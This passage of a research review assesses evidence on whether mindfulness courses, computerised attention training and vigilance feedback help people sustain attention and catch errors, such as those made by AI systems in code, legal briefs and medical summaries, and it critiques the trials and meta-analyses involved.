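All of these studies mainly compare average scores for a whole test. Reviewers may also want to know whether training keeps performance from falling during a session. *The Effects of Short-Form Mindfulness Training on the Vigilance Decrement* (Tsukahara, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 232 US Army soldiers undergoing intensive training. An eight-hour mindfulness course over four weeks was given to 161 soldiers, and the other 71 had no course. All took a 20-minute SART before and after.

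Between the two tests, overall accuracy and the steadiness of reaction times declined less in the trained soldiers. Within each test, accuracy fell and reaction times became more variable as the test went on, and the course made no detectable difference to this decline.

This null result is more useful than MacCoon's because the study was four times as large. But a comparison of 161 people with 71 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.4 standard deviations. A 20-minute test may also be too short to reveal a benefit that appears after an hour. The result comes from a conference poster, and Jha's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists no journal article on it as of August.

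If this pattern held up, it would still be useful to an employer, because a reviewer who lapses less throughout a review catches more errors, even if their detection rate falls as steeply as before. But the comparison group took no course, so the trained soldiers may have scored better simply because they tried harder on the second test.

#### Why practice time is weak evidence

Tsukahara and colleagues found a smaller decline among the trained soldiers who had practised more, and concluded that greater practice "further protects against the vigilance decrement". Their data do not justify this conclusion, because the soldiers, like the meditators in the Shamatha follow-up, chose how much to practise.

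A soldier on the course who sleeps well and has light duties may meditate for 15 minutes most evenings, while one on night exercises may rarely find the time. The first will probably stay more alert through a 20-minute test, whether or not meditation has any effect. Conscientious people may also be more likely both to complete their homework and to persist with a boring test.

Steadier attention may also make it easier to keep practising. Tsukahara and colleagues link practice to the decline during the second test, so the people who practised most may already have had a shallower decline before the course.

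Soldiers who practised more also did better in an earlier study, *Practice Is Protective* (Jha, Morrison and colleagues, 2016). Performance stayed stable among those who practised a lot and declined among those who practised little or had no training. The same explanations apply here, because finding the association in another group of volunteers makes it less likely to be a fluke but doesn't make it more likely that practice was the cause. MacCoon and colleagues found no reliable link between practice and attention, although their participants did far more homework than most of the soldiers.

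To find out whether practice matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of it and get them to comply. The 2015 comparison of practice-based and lecture-based courses came closest, because the soldiers did not choose their course. Its results favoured practice, but it included only a small number of platoons.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

If the benefit is small, single trials with 50 or 100 people will keep producing contradictory results. Meta-analyses pool many trials to get a more precise estimate. Four recent meta-analyses found some benefit for thinking or attention in general, but they differ on how large it is and whether it extends to sustained attention.

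*The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults* (Whitfield et al., 2022) included only randomised trials with objective tests. *Mindfulness as Attention Training* (Verhaeghen, 2021) focused on attention and also covered long-term meditators and people who are naturally more mindful. *Meditation, Mindfulness, and Attention* (Sumantry and Stewart, 2021) covered several kinds of attention and found improvements in accuracy but not in reaction times. *Mindfulness enhances cognitive functioning* (Zainal and Newman, 2023) pooled 111 randomised trials.

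| Meta-analysis | What the estimate covers | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfield and colleagues | All cognitive tests | 0.15 |
| Whitfield and colleagues | Attention tests | 0.12, with an interval that includes zero |
| Whitfield and colleagues | Alerting | 0.08 |
| Verhaeghen | Attention tests after mindfulness training | 0.29 |
| Zainal and Newman | Outcomes that improved, compared with active controls | 0.19 to 0.39 |

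Alerting means becoming and staying ready for a signal, so it is the closest of these categories to sustained attention. At a g of 0.08, the average person on a mindfulness course scores better than 53% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the courses had no effect. At a g of 0.29, the figure is 61%.

#### Choosing and labelling the outcomes

Zainal and Newman's range in the table, 0.19 to 0.39, covers only the outcomes on which mindfulness had a clear effect, including sustained attention. They found no effect on several others, such as processing speed. Leaving those out makes the typical benefit look larger than it is, so comparing the range with Whitfield's 0.15 does not show that one team found twice the effect.

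Researchers also have to decide what each test measures. The SART could count as a test of sustained attention, because it is long and dull, or of inhibition, because people have to hold back a key press. If one team classifies a positive SART result as attention and another classifies it as executive function, they will get different averages for attention from the same data. Whitfield and colleagues did find a small but clear benefit for executive function, at 0.15, and a larger one for working memory, at 0.23.

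A single test also produces several scores. In the special operations study, the four-week course improved accuracy, had an uncertain effect on variability and did not change average speed. A meta-analysis that used only the accuracy score would show a benefit, while one that averaged all three would show a much smaller one. Sumantry and Stewart's split between accuracy and speed suggests that the choice of score can determine the result. Accuracy is the better measure for reviewers, since a firm mostly wants them to catch errors rather than respond quickly.

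#### Asking people how attentive they are

Zainal and Newman accepted trials with either an objective test or a questionnaire about the person's own thinking, while Whitfield and colleagues accepted only trials with objective tests. Questionnaires are likely to show larger benefits, because people who have spent eight weeks learning to be attentive know which answers are expected. On the two-week special operations course, for example, the men reported fewer lapses, but their test scores did not improve.

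This can raise an estimate for cognition as a whole, but it cannot explain why Zainal and Newman found a benefit on tests of sustained attention while Whitfield and colleagues found no clear benefit for attention. That difference might be due to Zainal and Newman's larger number of trials or to differences in how the two teams classified the tests.

#### Comparison groups

Whitfield and colleagues found that mindfulness programmes did better than no treatment or a waiting list, but not clearly better than active controls. In Zainal and Newman's analysis, the advantage was 0.26 to 0.64 over no treatment or a waiting list, and 0.19 to 0.39 over active controls. So part of the apparent benefit of mindfulness probably comes from taking any course. The two teams disagree about whether mindfulness has any benefit beyond that.

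Active controls vary widely in quality. MacCoon's health programme closely matched the mindfulness course. A few leaflets or a documentary would be a much weaker comparison, even if they were grouped with MacCoon's programme in a meta-analysis.

An employer that only wants better reviewing might not care about this distinction, since it still benefits if people catch more errors because a course made them feel valued and motivated. But in that case a cheaper course might work just as well, and the benefit might disappear once the novelty wore off.

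#### Small trials and missing results

Small trials with statistically significant results tend to overstate the benefit. With 25 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant. If the true benefit is 0.15, any significant result in favour of mindfulness from a trial of that size is at least 3.8 times the true benefit. Journals and researchers usually prefer significant results, so these overestimates are more likely to be published and raise the average published effect. A trial would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 0.15, far more than any trial described here had.

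Dropouts can push estimates in the same direction, because people who find a course useless are more likely to leave it. Zainal and Newman found larger effects in trials that analysed only the people who completed the study than in trials that analysed everyone assigned to a group. An employer would also be paying for the people who drop out.

The benefit of a short course on a typical attention test is probably closer to Whitfield's 0.12 than to Verhaeghen's 0.29. Whitfield's stricter choice of outcomes fits the reviewer's situation better, and most of the known biases inflate the estimates. But the interval around 0.12 includes zero, and most of the trials in both analyses were about other kinds of attention or about thinking in general. None of the four meta-analyses estimated the effect on the vigilance decrement itself.

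The average may also hide differences between people. Zainal and Newman found larger effects among people with elevated psychiatric symptoms than among healthy ones, which makes sense if worry keeps distracting them from the test. But Whitfield and colleagues found a clear benefit in studies of people without a clinical condition and in adults over 60. An employer could not yet use these results to choose which reviewers to train.

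## Computerised attention training and transfer to other tasks

Unlike meditation, computerised exercises give people a score after every session. The score almost always rises with practice, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better attention.

### Why scores rise

Suppose the analyst spends ten minutes a day on a digit exercise like the SART. On the first day they wrongly press for 14 of 27 threes, and a month later for 6. Their attention may have improved, but they may also have learned that pressing slightly later gives them time to stop. That strategy works only because the digits come at a fixed pace. They may also recognise a 3 faster in the program's typeface. They have taken the test before, and after five hours of exercises they probably expect to do well and try harder.

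Retesting alone can raise scores noticeably. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people trained online for six weeks on either working memory or processing speed, while a third group did no training. Scores on several memory and intelligence tests rose, but no group gained clearly more than the others. A company that tested only its own customers could have presented these gains as a benefit of its product.

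Learned strategies are harder to detect. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* points out that when an exercise and a test look alike, people may do better on the test because they reuse a strategy or because an underlying skill has improved. Better attention would help the analyst, but a strategy such as timing a key press well would not.

A trial can rule out most of these explanations. The table lists what it needs, drawing mainly on Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*

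| Other reason for a higher score | What the trial needs |
|---|---|
| People have taken the test before | Random assignment, and a control group that takes the same tests at the same times |
| They learned a strategy or got used to the material | Several tests that differ from the exercise in content, pace and type of response |
| They had more contact with researchers or tried harder | An active control that is as demanding and engaging as the training |
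| They expected to improve | A measure of how much each group expects to improve on each test |
| Researchers reported only the tests that went well | A public list of all the tests and analyses before the trial starts |

Expectations are a particular problem in training studies because participants know what training they have had, whereas in a drug trial a sugar pill can look exactly like the real one. Someone who has spent ten hours on attention exercises expects to do better on an attention test, but someone who spent that time on crosswords may not. Using crosswords as an active control would therefore not remove this difference in expectations.

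Researchers often give participants many tests, so some may show a benefit by chance. If training has no effect and a trial uses 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Simons and colleagues cite an analysis of large trials funded by the US heart institute, in which 57% of trials before 2000 reported a benefit, compared with 8% after researchers had to register their plans in advance.

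### The main tests of far transfer

In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues worked with the BBC to run one of the largest trials of computerised brain training. For six weeks, 11,430 people either did online exercises in skills such as reasoning, memory and attention, or looked up answers to obscure questions. According to *Evaluating Weaknesses of “Perceptual-Cognitive Training” and “Brain Training” Methods in Sport*, people improved at the exercises they practised, but the gains did not carry over to other tests, even closely related ones.

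The trial was much better at detecting small effects than others in this field, but it required little training. Owen's team asked for at least ten minutes three times a week, or about three hours in total, and *Online games training aging brains* criticises how little some participants trained. The final tests covered reasoning and memory but did not measure vigilance or error detection.

In 2014, more than 70 scientists signed a letter saying there was no compelling evidence that brain games prevent cognitive decline, and 133 signed a reply saying that some kinds of training do help in everyday life. Simons and colleagues later examined the published trials that supporters and companies cited. They found extensive evidence of improvement on the trained tasks, less on closely related tasks, and little on distant tasks or in everyday life. None of the trials met all of the review's standards.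 This weakens the case for brain training, because supporters had presumably cited their best evidence.

Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) found that the benefits of working-memory training shrink as the test becomes less like the training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises their meta-analysis of 87 studies. The gain over active controls was about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or close copies, about 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and below 0.1 on tests such as reading comprehension and arithmetic. The average trained person would thus do better than about 79% of controls on the trained tasks, but no more than 54% on the least similar tests. The summary gives no result for vigilance.

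Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants in all, in what statisticians call a second-order meta-analysis. It averages the meta-analyses and checks whether they differ by more than chance. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the estimates for far transfer:

| Training | All studies | Active controls only, corrected for publication bias |
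|---|---|---|
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| All types combined | 0.12 | 0.00 |

When the researchers allowed for placebo effects, near transfer remained but far transfer disappeared. This fits an earlier finding in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) that better-designed studies of chess, music and working-memory training show smaller effects.

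Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer does not exist, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Corrections for publication bias are estimates, some types of training had very few trials with active controls, and sustained-attention exercises were not a separate category. But the effects of the different types of training varied no more than expected by chance, so there is no obvious reason to expect attention exercises to be an exception.

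Other reviewers have been a little more positive. Of the 16 meta-analyses in *Training Willpower*, ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But new trials have mostly found the same pattern as earlier ones. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, a 2025 trial, 103 healthy older adults used a brain-training app or an active control for three months. The app group improved on every task they trained on, but gained no more than the control group on tests of attention, memory, processing speed or language.

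### The ACTIVE trial

The best-known evidence in favour of computerised training comes from ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), a US trial of 2,802 people aged 65 and over. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in speed of processing, memory or reasoning, or to a control group that had no training and no contact. In the speed training, people searched for objects on a computer screen while dividing their attention between two tasks, and the displays became briefer and more complex as they improved.

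Each course had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The researchers randomly chose some of the people who completed at least eight sessions to have up to eight booster sessions, some at 11 months after the start and the rest at 35 months.

Right after training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved on tests of speed, and the group still had an advantage ten years later. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* cites a 48% reduction in at-fault car collisions among trained drivers. Avoiding collisions is closer to error detection than most outcomes are, since drivers have to notice occasional hazards. But people trained in reasoning also had about half as many at-fault collisions as the controls, so the benefit may not have come from faster visual attention.

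*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) linked 2,021 of the participants to their medical insurance claims. The hazard ratio in the table compares the rate of dementia diagnosis in each training group with the rate in the control group. A ratio of 0.75 means a 25% lower rate.

| Group | Diagnosed within 20 years | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
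|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | |
| Memory, everyone | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning, everyone | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed, everyone | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed, with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed, without boosters | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) reported the 25% figure. The diagnoses came from insurance records, so participants could not have produced this result by trying harder on a test, which makes it more impressive than most findings on brain training.

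That figure compares people who completed most of their training and had boosters with the whole control group, which includes people who might have dropped out if they had been assigned to training. The fairer comparison is between people who completed speed training and were then randomly assigned to get boosters or not. The rate was 19% lower with boosters, but the confidence interval reached 1.00, the value for no difference.

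The trial also doesn't clearly show that speed training did better than the other courses. The three ratios are almost identical when all participants are included. Among people who had boosters, the ratio was 0.86 for memory and 0.83 for reasoning, and both intervals largely overlap with the one for speed. The public registration of the analysis also left out the boosters, although they were part of the trial from the start. One author owns stock in Posit Science, which sells the speed exercise.

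Even if the training does delay dementia, that is very different from helping a healthy 35-year-old analyst catch wrong figures. Coe and colleagues did not measure vigilance or error detection. Posit Science also sells Freeze Frame, which sounds more relevant to reviewers because it targets alertness. The trial that cites the collision result used the company's exercises, but its main outcome was a protein that helps transport the brain chemical acetylcholine.

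### Action video games and brain feedback

Players of action video games, such as first-person shooters, track several moving objects and react to sudden events at the edge of the screen. Regular players do better than other people on many attention tests, but people with fast reactions may be more likely to take up these games.

Benoit Bediou and colleagues (2018) therefore analysed comparisons of regular action-game players with other people separately from training trials. Regular players scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than other people. In the trials, people assigned to play action games gained 0.34 standard deviations more than those assigned other commercial games. The clearest gains were in spatial skills and in deliberately choosing what to attend to. Bediou's team also estimated that published effects were about 30% larger than those in the full set of studies.

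This conflicts with the estimate of −0.01 from Sala's team. Both teams took active controls into account, so the difference must come from their choice of studies and outcomes and their corrections for missing results. Neither estimate is for vigilance or error detection. Action games also keep people alert with events every few seconds, which an analyst checking a long, mostly correct spreadsheet cannot rely on.

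Megan deBettencourt and colleagues (2015) trained attention using feedback from brain scans. People in a scanner looked at pictures of faces laid over pictures of scenes. They had to attend to either the faces or the scenes, pressing a button for most of those pictures but not for a rare kind. A computer estimated from their brain activity how well they were attending. When their attention slipped, the computer made the relevant picture fainter, which made the task harder and gave them a chance to notice the lapse.

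People who trained this way later made better judgements on the same task without feedback, and they improved more than a control group whose feedback was based on someone else's brain activity. This is a strong control because both groups had the same equipment and similar expectations. The task also measured lapses over a long run of routine responses. But the groups were small, and the researchers tested people on the task they had trained on. *Neurocognitive therapeutics* describes a version in which people with symptoms of depression learned to ignore sad faces.

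A later study, *Enhanced attention-related alertness following right anterior insular cortex neurofeedback training*, taught healthy people to raise activity in one brain region. It used two control groups and reported lasting changes in alertness. Neither this study nor deBettencourt's measured whether people found more errors in documents, and few firms could train their reviewers in a brain scanner.

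### Trials that measured vigilance

A few trials have tested computer-trained people on a vigilance task they had not practised. The most encouraging is *Integrated cognitive and physical fitness training enhances attention abilities in older adults*. Researchers randomly assigned 49 people to a video game that combined attention tasks with physical exercise, or to a control programme chosen to create similar expectations. People who played the game improved more on a vigilance test, and the benefit was still present a year later. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the exercise, and younger reviewers may have less to gain.

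*N‐back training and transfer effects revealed by behavioral responses and EEG* tested a common working-memory exercise in which people see a series of items and report when the current one matches the one n places earlier. After ten sessions, young adults did better than an untrained group on another n-back task and on a reasoning test. The researchers also gave everyone a standard test of sustained attention, but they don't report any transfer to it.

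Alertness has also improved in some trials, but not reliably. In *A randomized controlled trial of brain training with non-action video games*, older adults became more alert and less distractible after training, but both gains had disappeared three months later. *Effects of Video Game Training on Measures of Selective Attention* used an active control and estimated the effect on alertness at 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.54. Alertness here meant how much a sound sped up people's responses, which is different from staying focused for half an hour.

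Self-alert training teaches a technique that people can use during other tasks. *The effects of a Self-Alert Training (SAT) program in adults with ADHD* traces the training to work with patients who had damage to the right side of the brain. While a patient did routine tasks, an experimenter made a loud noise and told them to pay attention. Patients gradually learned to prompt themselves, first with words and then silently, and they improved on several tasks they hadn't practised. An analyst could prompt themselves in this way every 20 rows, even if their underlying capacity for attention stayed the same. But these patients had much more serious attention problems than a bored analyst does.

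#### Practising vigilance with feedback

Researchers have also trained people on vigilance tasks directly, usually by telling them whether each response was right. Szalma (1997), in *Intraclass and Interclass Transfer in Training for Vigilance*, used this method with 96 students. They first watched a screen for 24 minutes, during which half heard a voice say "correct", "false alarm" or "miss", while the others heard only "save" after each response. After a 15-minute break, everyone spent 32 minutes without feedback looking for two slightly misaligned lines. Signals appeared in 3.6% of the displays in both sessions.

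In the first session, a third of the students practised on the same lines. Another third did a simultaneous task, comparing the distances of two dots from a disc. The rest did a successive task, judging whether a single dot was farther from the disc than usual.

Feedback raised sensitivity (d′) on the later line test for students who practised with the lines or with two dots. It had no clear effect for those who practised with one dot, even though the one-dot and two-dot displays looked very similar. Szalma concluded that training carries over only between tasks that require the same kind of judgement.

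This limit is uncertain. Each group had only 16 students, and those who had feedback with one dot scored between the other trained groups and the controls, so they may have had a smaller benefit that the study could not detect. In an earlier experiment that Szalma describes, practice on a successive task helped somewhat with a simultaneous one. Feedback did not prevent the vigilance decrement, because sensitivity fell during the line test in every group.

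Feedback also made students who had practised on either simultaneous task more cautious about reporting signals. This can cancel out the benefit for hits, because the formulas for d′ and c together give:

z(hit rate) = d′ ÷ 2 − c

If training raised the analyst's d′ from 1.81 to 2.21 and their c from 0.38 to 0.58, they would still catch 14 of the 20 wrong figures. Their false alarms would fall from 48 to about 22, which would save time.

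In another experiment, reported in *Training for Vigilance*, feedback made people more cautious without improving their sensitivity. Their reports of a signal were more often right, but their decisions to let something pass were more often wrong. That makes such feedback a poor choice for a firm that mainly wants to stop errors. In *A Preliminary Study Examining Novel Training Paradigms For Vigilance*, practice raised sensitivity during training, but the later test showed only a trend towards higher sensitivity.

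### Shared elements and the reviewer's work

In the early 1900s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike argued that practice on one task helps with another only if the two share elements, such as facts, habits or mental steps. He found that students who practised estimating the areas of rectangles got better at it but did not improve with other shapes. His work challenged the belief, held by many teachers for centuries, that any hard exercise strengthens general mental abilities such as concentration.

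Waris, Soveri and Laine (2015), in *Transfer after Working Memory Updating Training*, found the kind of pattern this theory predicts. They assigned 31 young adults to five weeks of either working-memory exercises or ordinary computer games. The trained group gained most on an n-back task, less on other tasks that required them to keep updating what they remembered, and least on tests of how much information they could hold in mind while working with it.

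Psychologists have no agreed way to define or count elements, so the theory is easier to apply after an experiment than before it. The weak results for far transfer suggest that most exercises train something narrower than attention itself. If they trained attention, and all tasks share it as an element, performance should improve on all of them. Listing the steps in a reviewer's work at least shows where a benefit is plausible.

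Suppose an AI system writes a function that calculates a shop's average delivery time, and the function crashes if the shop has made no deliveries. To find the error, the reviewer has to follow the values from line to line, think of the case with no deliveries, and know that the program will then divide by zero. An n-back exercise also requires people to hold and update items in memory, so it might help with following the values, but it gives no practice in thinking of unusual cases or in programming.

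**Checking a legal citation.** An AI-written brief cites a court decision to show that a landlord had to return a deposit within 30 days. The reviewer has to find the decision, check the name, date and page, read enough to see whether it supports the claim, and check that no later court has overruled it. Selective-attention exercises are somewhat like comparing names and numbers, so they might help the reviewer spot a wrong page number. If the case doesn't exist, the reviewer only has to search for it to find out, but a reviewer who trusts the citation may never search. Deciding whether the judgment supports the claim takes legal knowledge.

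**Checking a medical summary.** An AI system condenses a 60-page patient record into one page. It changes a dose from 0.5 mg to 5 mg and omits that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The reviewer can find the wrong dose by comparing two numbers, much as the analyst does. To notice the omission, they have to read the record closely, recognise that warfarin matters, and remember to look for it in the summary. Sustained attention probably matters more here than in the other two examples, because a reviewer whose mind wanders when the record mentions warfarin may never learn that the patient takes it.

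Like reviewing summaries, the digit exercise requires people to stay focused through long stretches of routine material. But its target always appears on the screen and looks the same, whereas a drug missing from a summary leaves nothing there to react to. An exercise that shared more steps with reviewing would need real records, plausible summaries and realistic omissions, which would make it practice at reviewing rather than attention training.

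## Mindfulness, work performance and reliance on AI

Meditation shares few steps with checking a spreadsheet, so Thorndike's theory gives little reason to expect it to help. But researchers have tested mindfulness on work quality and judgement, which are closer to review than the SART's stream of digits. If meditation strengthens something that reviewers use, these trials are more likely than the SART to show it.

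### Performance at work

*Mindfulness-Based Programmes for Work Performance* (Vainre, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 randomised trials with 16,054 participants, mostly employees and students. The programmes lasted about eight weeks on average and included 16 hours of guided meditation. The main outcome was task performance, meaning the quantity and quality of assigned work, up to four weeks after the programme. Only 30 trials measured it in that period, and the researchers could pool 26 of them.

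| Comparison | Trials | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No programme or a waiting list | 22 | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) |
| The same, employees only | 14 | 0.16 (−0.10 to 0.42) |
| The same, students only | 8 | 0.43 (0.18 to 0.67) |
| The same, 5 to 24 weeks after the programme | 13 | 0.03 (−0.10 to 0.15) |
| Another programme meant to improve performance | 4 | 0.12 (−0.30 to 0.55) |

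A g of 0.25 means that the average person on a mindfulness programme did better than about 60% of people who didn't take one. For employees, this figure is 56%, and the interval for the effect includes zero. The gap between employees and students could be due to chance, and Vainre and colleagues argue that students' essays and reports resemble the work of analysts and journalists. Still, an employer should probably expect a result closer to the one for employees.

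The benefit also seems to fade. Vainre and colleagues write that the effects may last several months, which fits some of their other outcomes, but their estimate for task performance after 5 to 24 weeks is almost zero. A firm that paid for 16 hours of guided meditation per reviewer might get slightly better work for a month or two.

Task performance can improve without any improvement in checking. The trials used 30 different measures of task performance, which is defined to include quantity as well as quality. An analyst who went from checking 500 figures a day to 600 could look more productive while letting more errors through.

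The estimated effect was 0.25 in trials that relied on people's ratings of their own work and 0.31 in trials that used other measures, such as grades. These results don't show that self-ratings exaggerate the effect, but both estimates are imprecise, so some exaggeration is still possible.

#### Why four trials settle little

Vainre and colleagues found no clear advantage for mindfulness over other programmes, but mainly because there was too little evidence to tell. The confidence interval, −0.30 to 0.55, includes a moderate disadvantage, no difference, and a benefit twice as large as the one found over no programme. With so few trials and such varied results, the average would have had to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant, so the analysis would probably have missed a true benefit of 0.25.

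The four trials were also a demanding test of mindfulness, because their comparison programmes were meant to improve performance too. If both programmes worked equally well, the difference between them would be zero. Only two trials of task performance used a placebo programme, which is not meant to improve performance, and two were too few for Vainre and colleagues to pool.

Mindfulness did slightly better than other programmes at helping people adapt to changes at work (g = 0.16, three trials), but no better than placebo programmes (g = 0.02, six trials). We would expect a real advantage over programmes designed to help to show up against placebos too, so this small one may well be due to chance.

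The evidence for the positive results is weak too. Vainre and colleagues judged every trial in the main analysis to be at high risk of bias. Some of this risk is unavoidable, but many trials also lost a lot of participants or had no published analysis plan. In 61 of the 99 trials, the researchers had some allegiance to the programme because they had designed or taught it. Vainre and colleagues also found 41 trials that were registered more than three years earlier but had no available results. If most of those trials had disappointing results, the true benefit is smaller than 0.25.

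### Soldiers, police officers and pilots

Nassif and colleagues (2023) ran two cluster-randomised trials, with 121 and 77 participants, to measure how well US military personnel performed their tasks after an eight-hour mindfulness course over four weeks. Vainre and colleagues could not include either trial in their average because the published analyses lacked the necessary figures. The comparison groups were on a waiting list, so even a clear gain could have come from extra effort.

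Dziego and colleagues (2024) gave 40 young adults a complex, changing task in which they had to work out the movements of targets. Participants could do up to 21 short online mindfulness sessions during one week, and those who did more performed better afterwards. This finding has the same weakness as the link between practice and attention in the military studies, because participants chose how much to practise.

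*Effects of mindful breathing meditation on stereotype expression* (Vieth and von Stockhausen, 2026) describes a trial of eight weeks of mindfulness training for police officers (Hunsinger and colleagues, 2019). Officers who took the course became no faster or more accurate at the Shooter Task than officers who did not. In this task, a Black or white man appears on a screen holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and the participant has to react within a fraction of a second. The trial had only 61 participants, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

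Airline pilots are a closer parallel to AI reviewers, since they supervise automated systems that rarely fail. In *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, Mohrmann (2026) argues that pilots trained to follow procedures struggle when a situation is ambiguous and no procedure fits. Mohrmann thinks it is safer for pilots to assume at first that they do not understand the situation, and to switch to a standard procedure once the situation proves simple. An analyst could similarly treat a tidy column of figures as unverified until they have checked it against the source.

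Mohrmann discusses mindfulness as one way to train this attitude and reports "tentative indications" from an exploratory case study that it improved pilots' responses to ambiguous situations. The study cannot show that mindfulness caused the improvement. Pilots may also benefit more from mindfulness than reviewers, because they sometimes have to overcome shock before they can think clearly. An analyst who sees a wrong revenue figure is seldom startled and usually has time to look it up.

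### Judgement

A reviewer who has noticed a discrepancy still has to reason about it. In 2021, Maymin and Langer reported that a few minutes of mindfulness made people better at avoiding common reasoning errors, such as ignoring how rare something is. The 32 people in their "mindful" group did better than two comparison groups on 19 of 22 questions. Other researchers have often cited this study as evidence for mindfulness in general.

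But the participants' main exercise was to look around and list three things they had never noticed before, and none of them meditated. Ellen Langer uses "mindfulness" to mean an active openness to new information, which she thinks people can switch on almost instantly. Two weeks of watching the breath might have quite different effects, so neither the original result nor a failure to repeat it is strong evidence about meditation.

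Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat it in two larger online trials, reported in *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*. One trial used the noticing exercise alone, and the other also used the original study's three remaining short exercises.

| Study | People analysed | Correct answers, exercise | Correct answers, no exercise |
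|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, all questions | 70 | 57% | 51% |
| First new trial, 11 questions | 479 | 43% | 44% |
| Second new trial, 13 questions | 299 | 45% | 47% |

The exercise made no clear difference in either new trial. In the first, Thiedmann and colleagues could also rule out a benefit as large as one extra correct answer out of 11, but the second trial was not precise enough to rule that out.

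They then reanalysed the original data and found no significant difference either. Maymin and Langer had counted how many questions the mindful group won, without allowing for chance differences between the people in each group. If one group of 32 happens to include a few unusually good reasoners, it will probably win most of the questions. Winning 19 of 22 is therefore much weaker evidence of a real effect than 19 heads in 22 tosses would be of a biased coin.

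Thiedmann and colleagues also asked participants about meditation. People who meditated more often did slightly worse on the reasoning questions, while those who described themselves as more mindful did slightly better. The link with self-described mindfulness disappeared in an analysis of the later trial that controlled for how rational and reflective people were. These associations do not show that meditation harms reasoning, and they illustrate why a mindfulness questionnaire is a poor substitute for a trial of training.

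In a trial by Noone and Hogan (2018), participants used either the Headspace meditation app or a sham meditation. The two groups did not differ significantly on several cognitive tests, including one of biased reasoning. The training may have been too short, and even a sham meditation might make people somewhat more mindful, as Ash and colleagues point out in their work on mindfulness and decisions.

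#### Avoiding unwelcome information

Meditation might also help people face information they would rather avoid. Suppose the analyst has approved 300 figures and then suspects that the AI system took them all from the previous year's column. Opening the report to check could mean starting again and admitting the mistake to a manager, so the analyst may prefer not to look.

Ash, Sgroi and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness reduces information avoidance*, randomly assigned 261 people who did not meditate to 15 minutes a day of guided meditation or relaxing music for two weeks. The same instructor introduced both activities, and both groups were told that their activity improved mood and wellbeing, which makes the music group a much better comparison than a waiting list. Afterwards, participants read 13 imaginary scenarios and rated how willing they would be to receive information that might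 cause worry or regret.

The meditation group was more willing by about 0.25 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.060, or 0.084 after adjusting for participants' backgrounds. Both are above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the paper's title overstates the result. The meditation group also reported reacting less to distressing thoughts, which is a plausible explanation if the effect is real.

The effect came mainly from scenarios about money and personal life. Being willing to receive news in an imaginary scenario is also different from being willing to reopen a 200-page report at the end of the workday. The idea still deserves a better test, because it suggests how meditation could help reviewers who are paying attention but avoiding a check.

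### Possible harms

Meditation could also make review worse. Wilson and colleagues (2015) found that people who had just done a short mindfulness exercise were more likely to falsely remember a word as having been on a list of closely related words. They suggested that observing thoughts without judging them makes it harder to tell whether one encountered something or only thought of it. An analyst who compares a figure with one remembered from an earlier page could have the same problem. Later research has not consistently found the effect, and keeping both figures on the screen would avoid the risk.

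Vieth and von Stockhausen tested whether meditation reduces the influence of stereotypes on split-second decisions. In their first experiment, 96 participants did a version of the Shooter Task in which they reported whether there was a gun instead of shooting. In the second, 69 participants were told to avoid or approach German and Turkish men holding knives or harmless objects. Participants practiced breathing meditation, practiced muscle relaxation or listened to podcasts, for a total of 45 minutes in the first experiment and 80 in the second. All of them thought they were in concentration training.

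The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until the person has enough to respond. The drift rate is the speed at which this evidence builds up. Like sensitivity (d′), it is higher when people distinguish the objects more easily. Stereotypes affect the decision if evidence builds up faster when the picture matches them.

Vieth and von Stockhausen conclude that meditation increased the effect of stereotypes in both experiments, but their comparisons give little support for this. The change in bias after meditation did not differ significantly from the change after listening to podcasts in either experiment. In the first experiment, meditators did become more biased relative to the relaxation group. In the second, the relaxation group started with a bias in the opposite direction and then lost it, so the comparison with that group cannot show that meditation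 is harmful.

The results were inconsistent on the skill that matters more for a reviewer, telling weapons from harmless objects. Meditators improved less than podcast listeners on three of the four kinds of picture in the first experiment, but more on three of the four in the second. The analysis may have made chance differences look reliable because it used a separate model for each group. This pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, making people within a group look more alike than they are.

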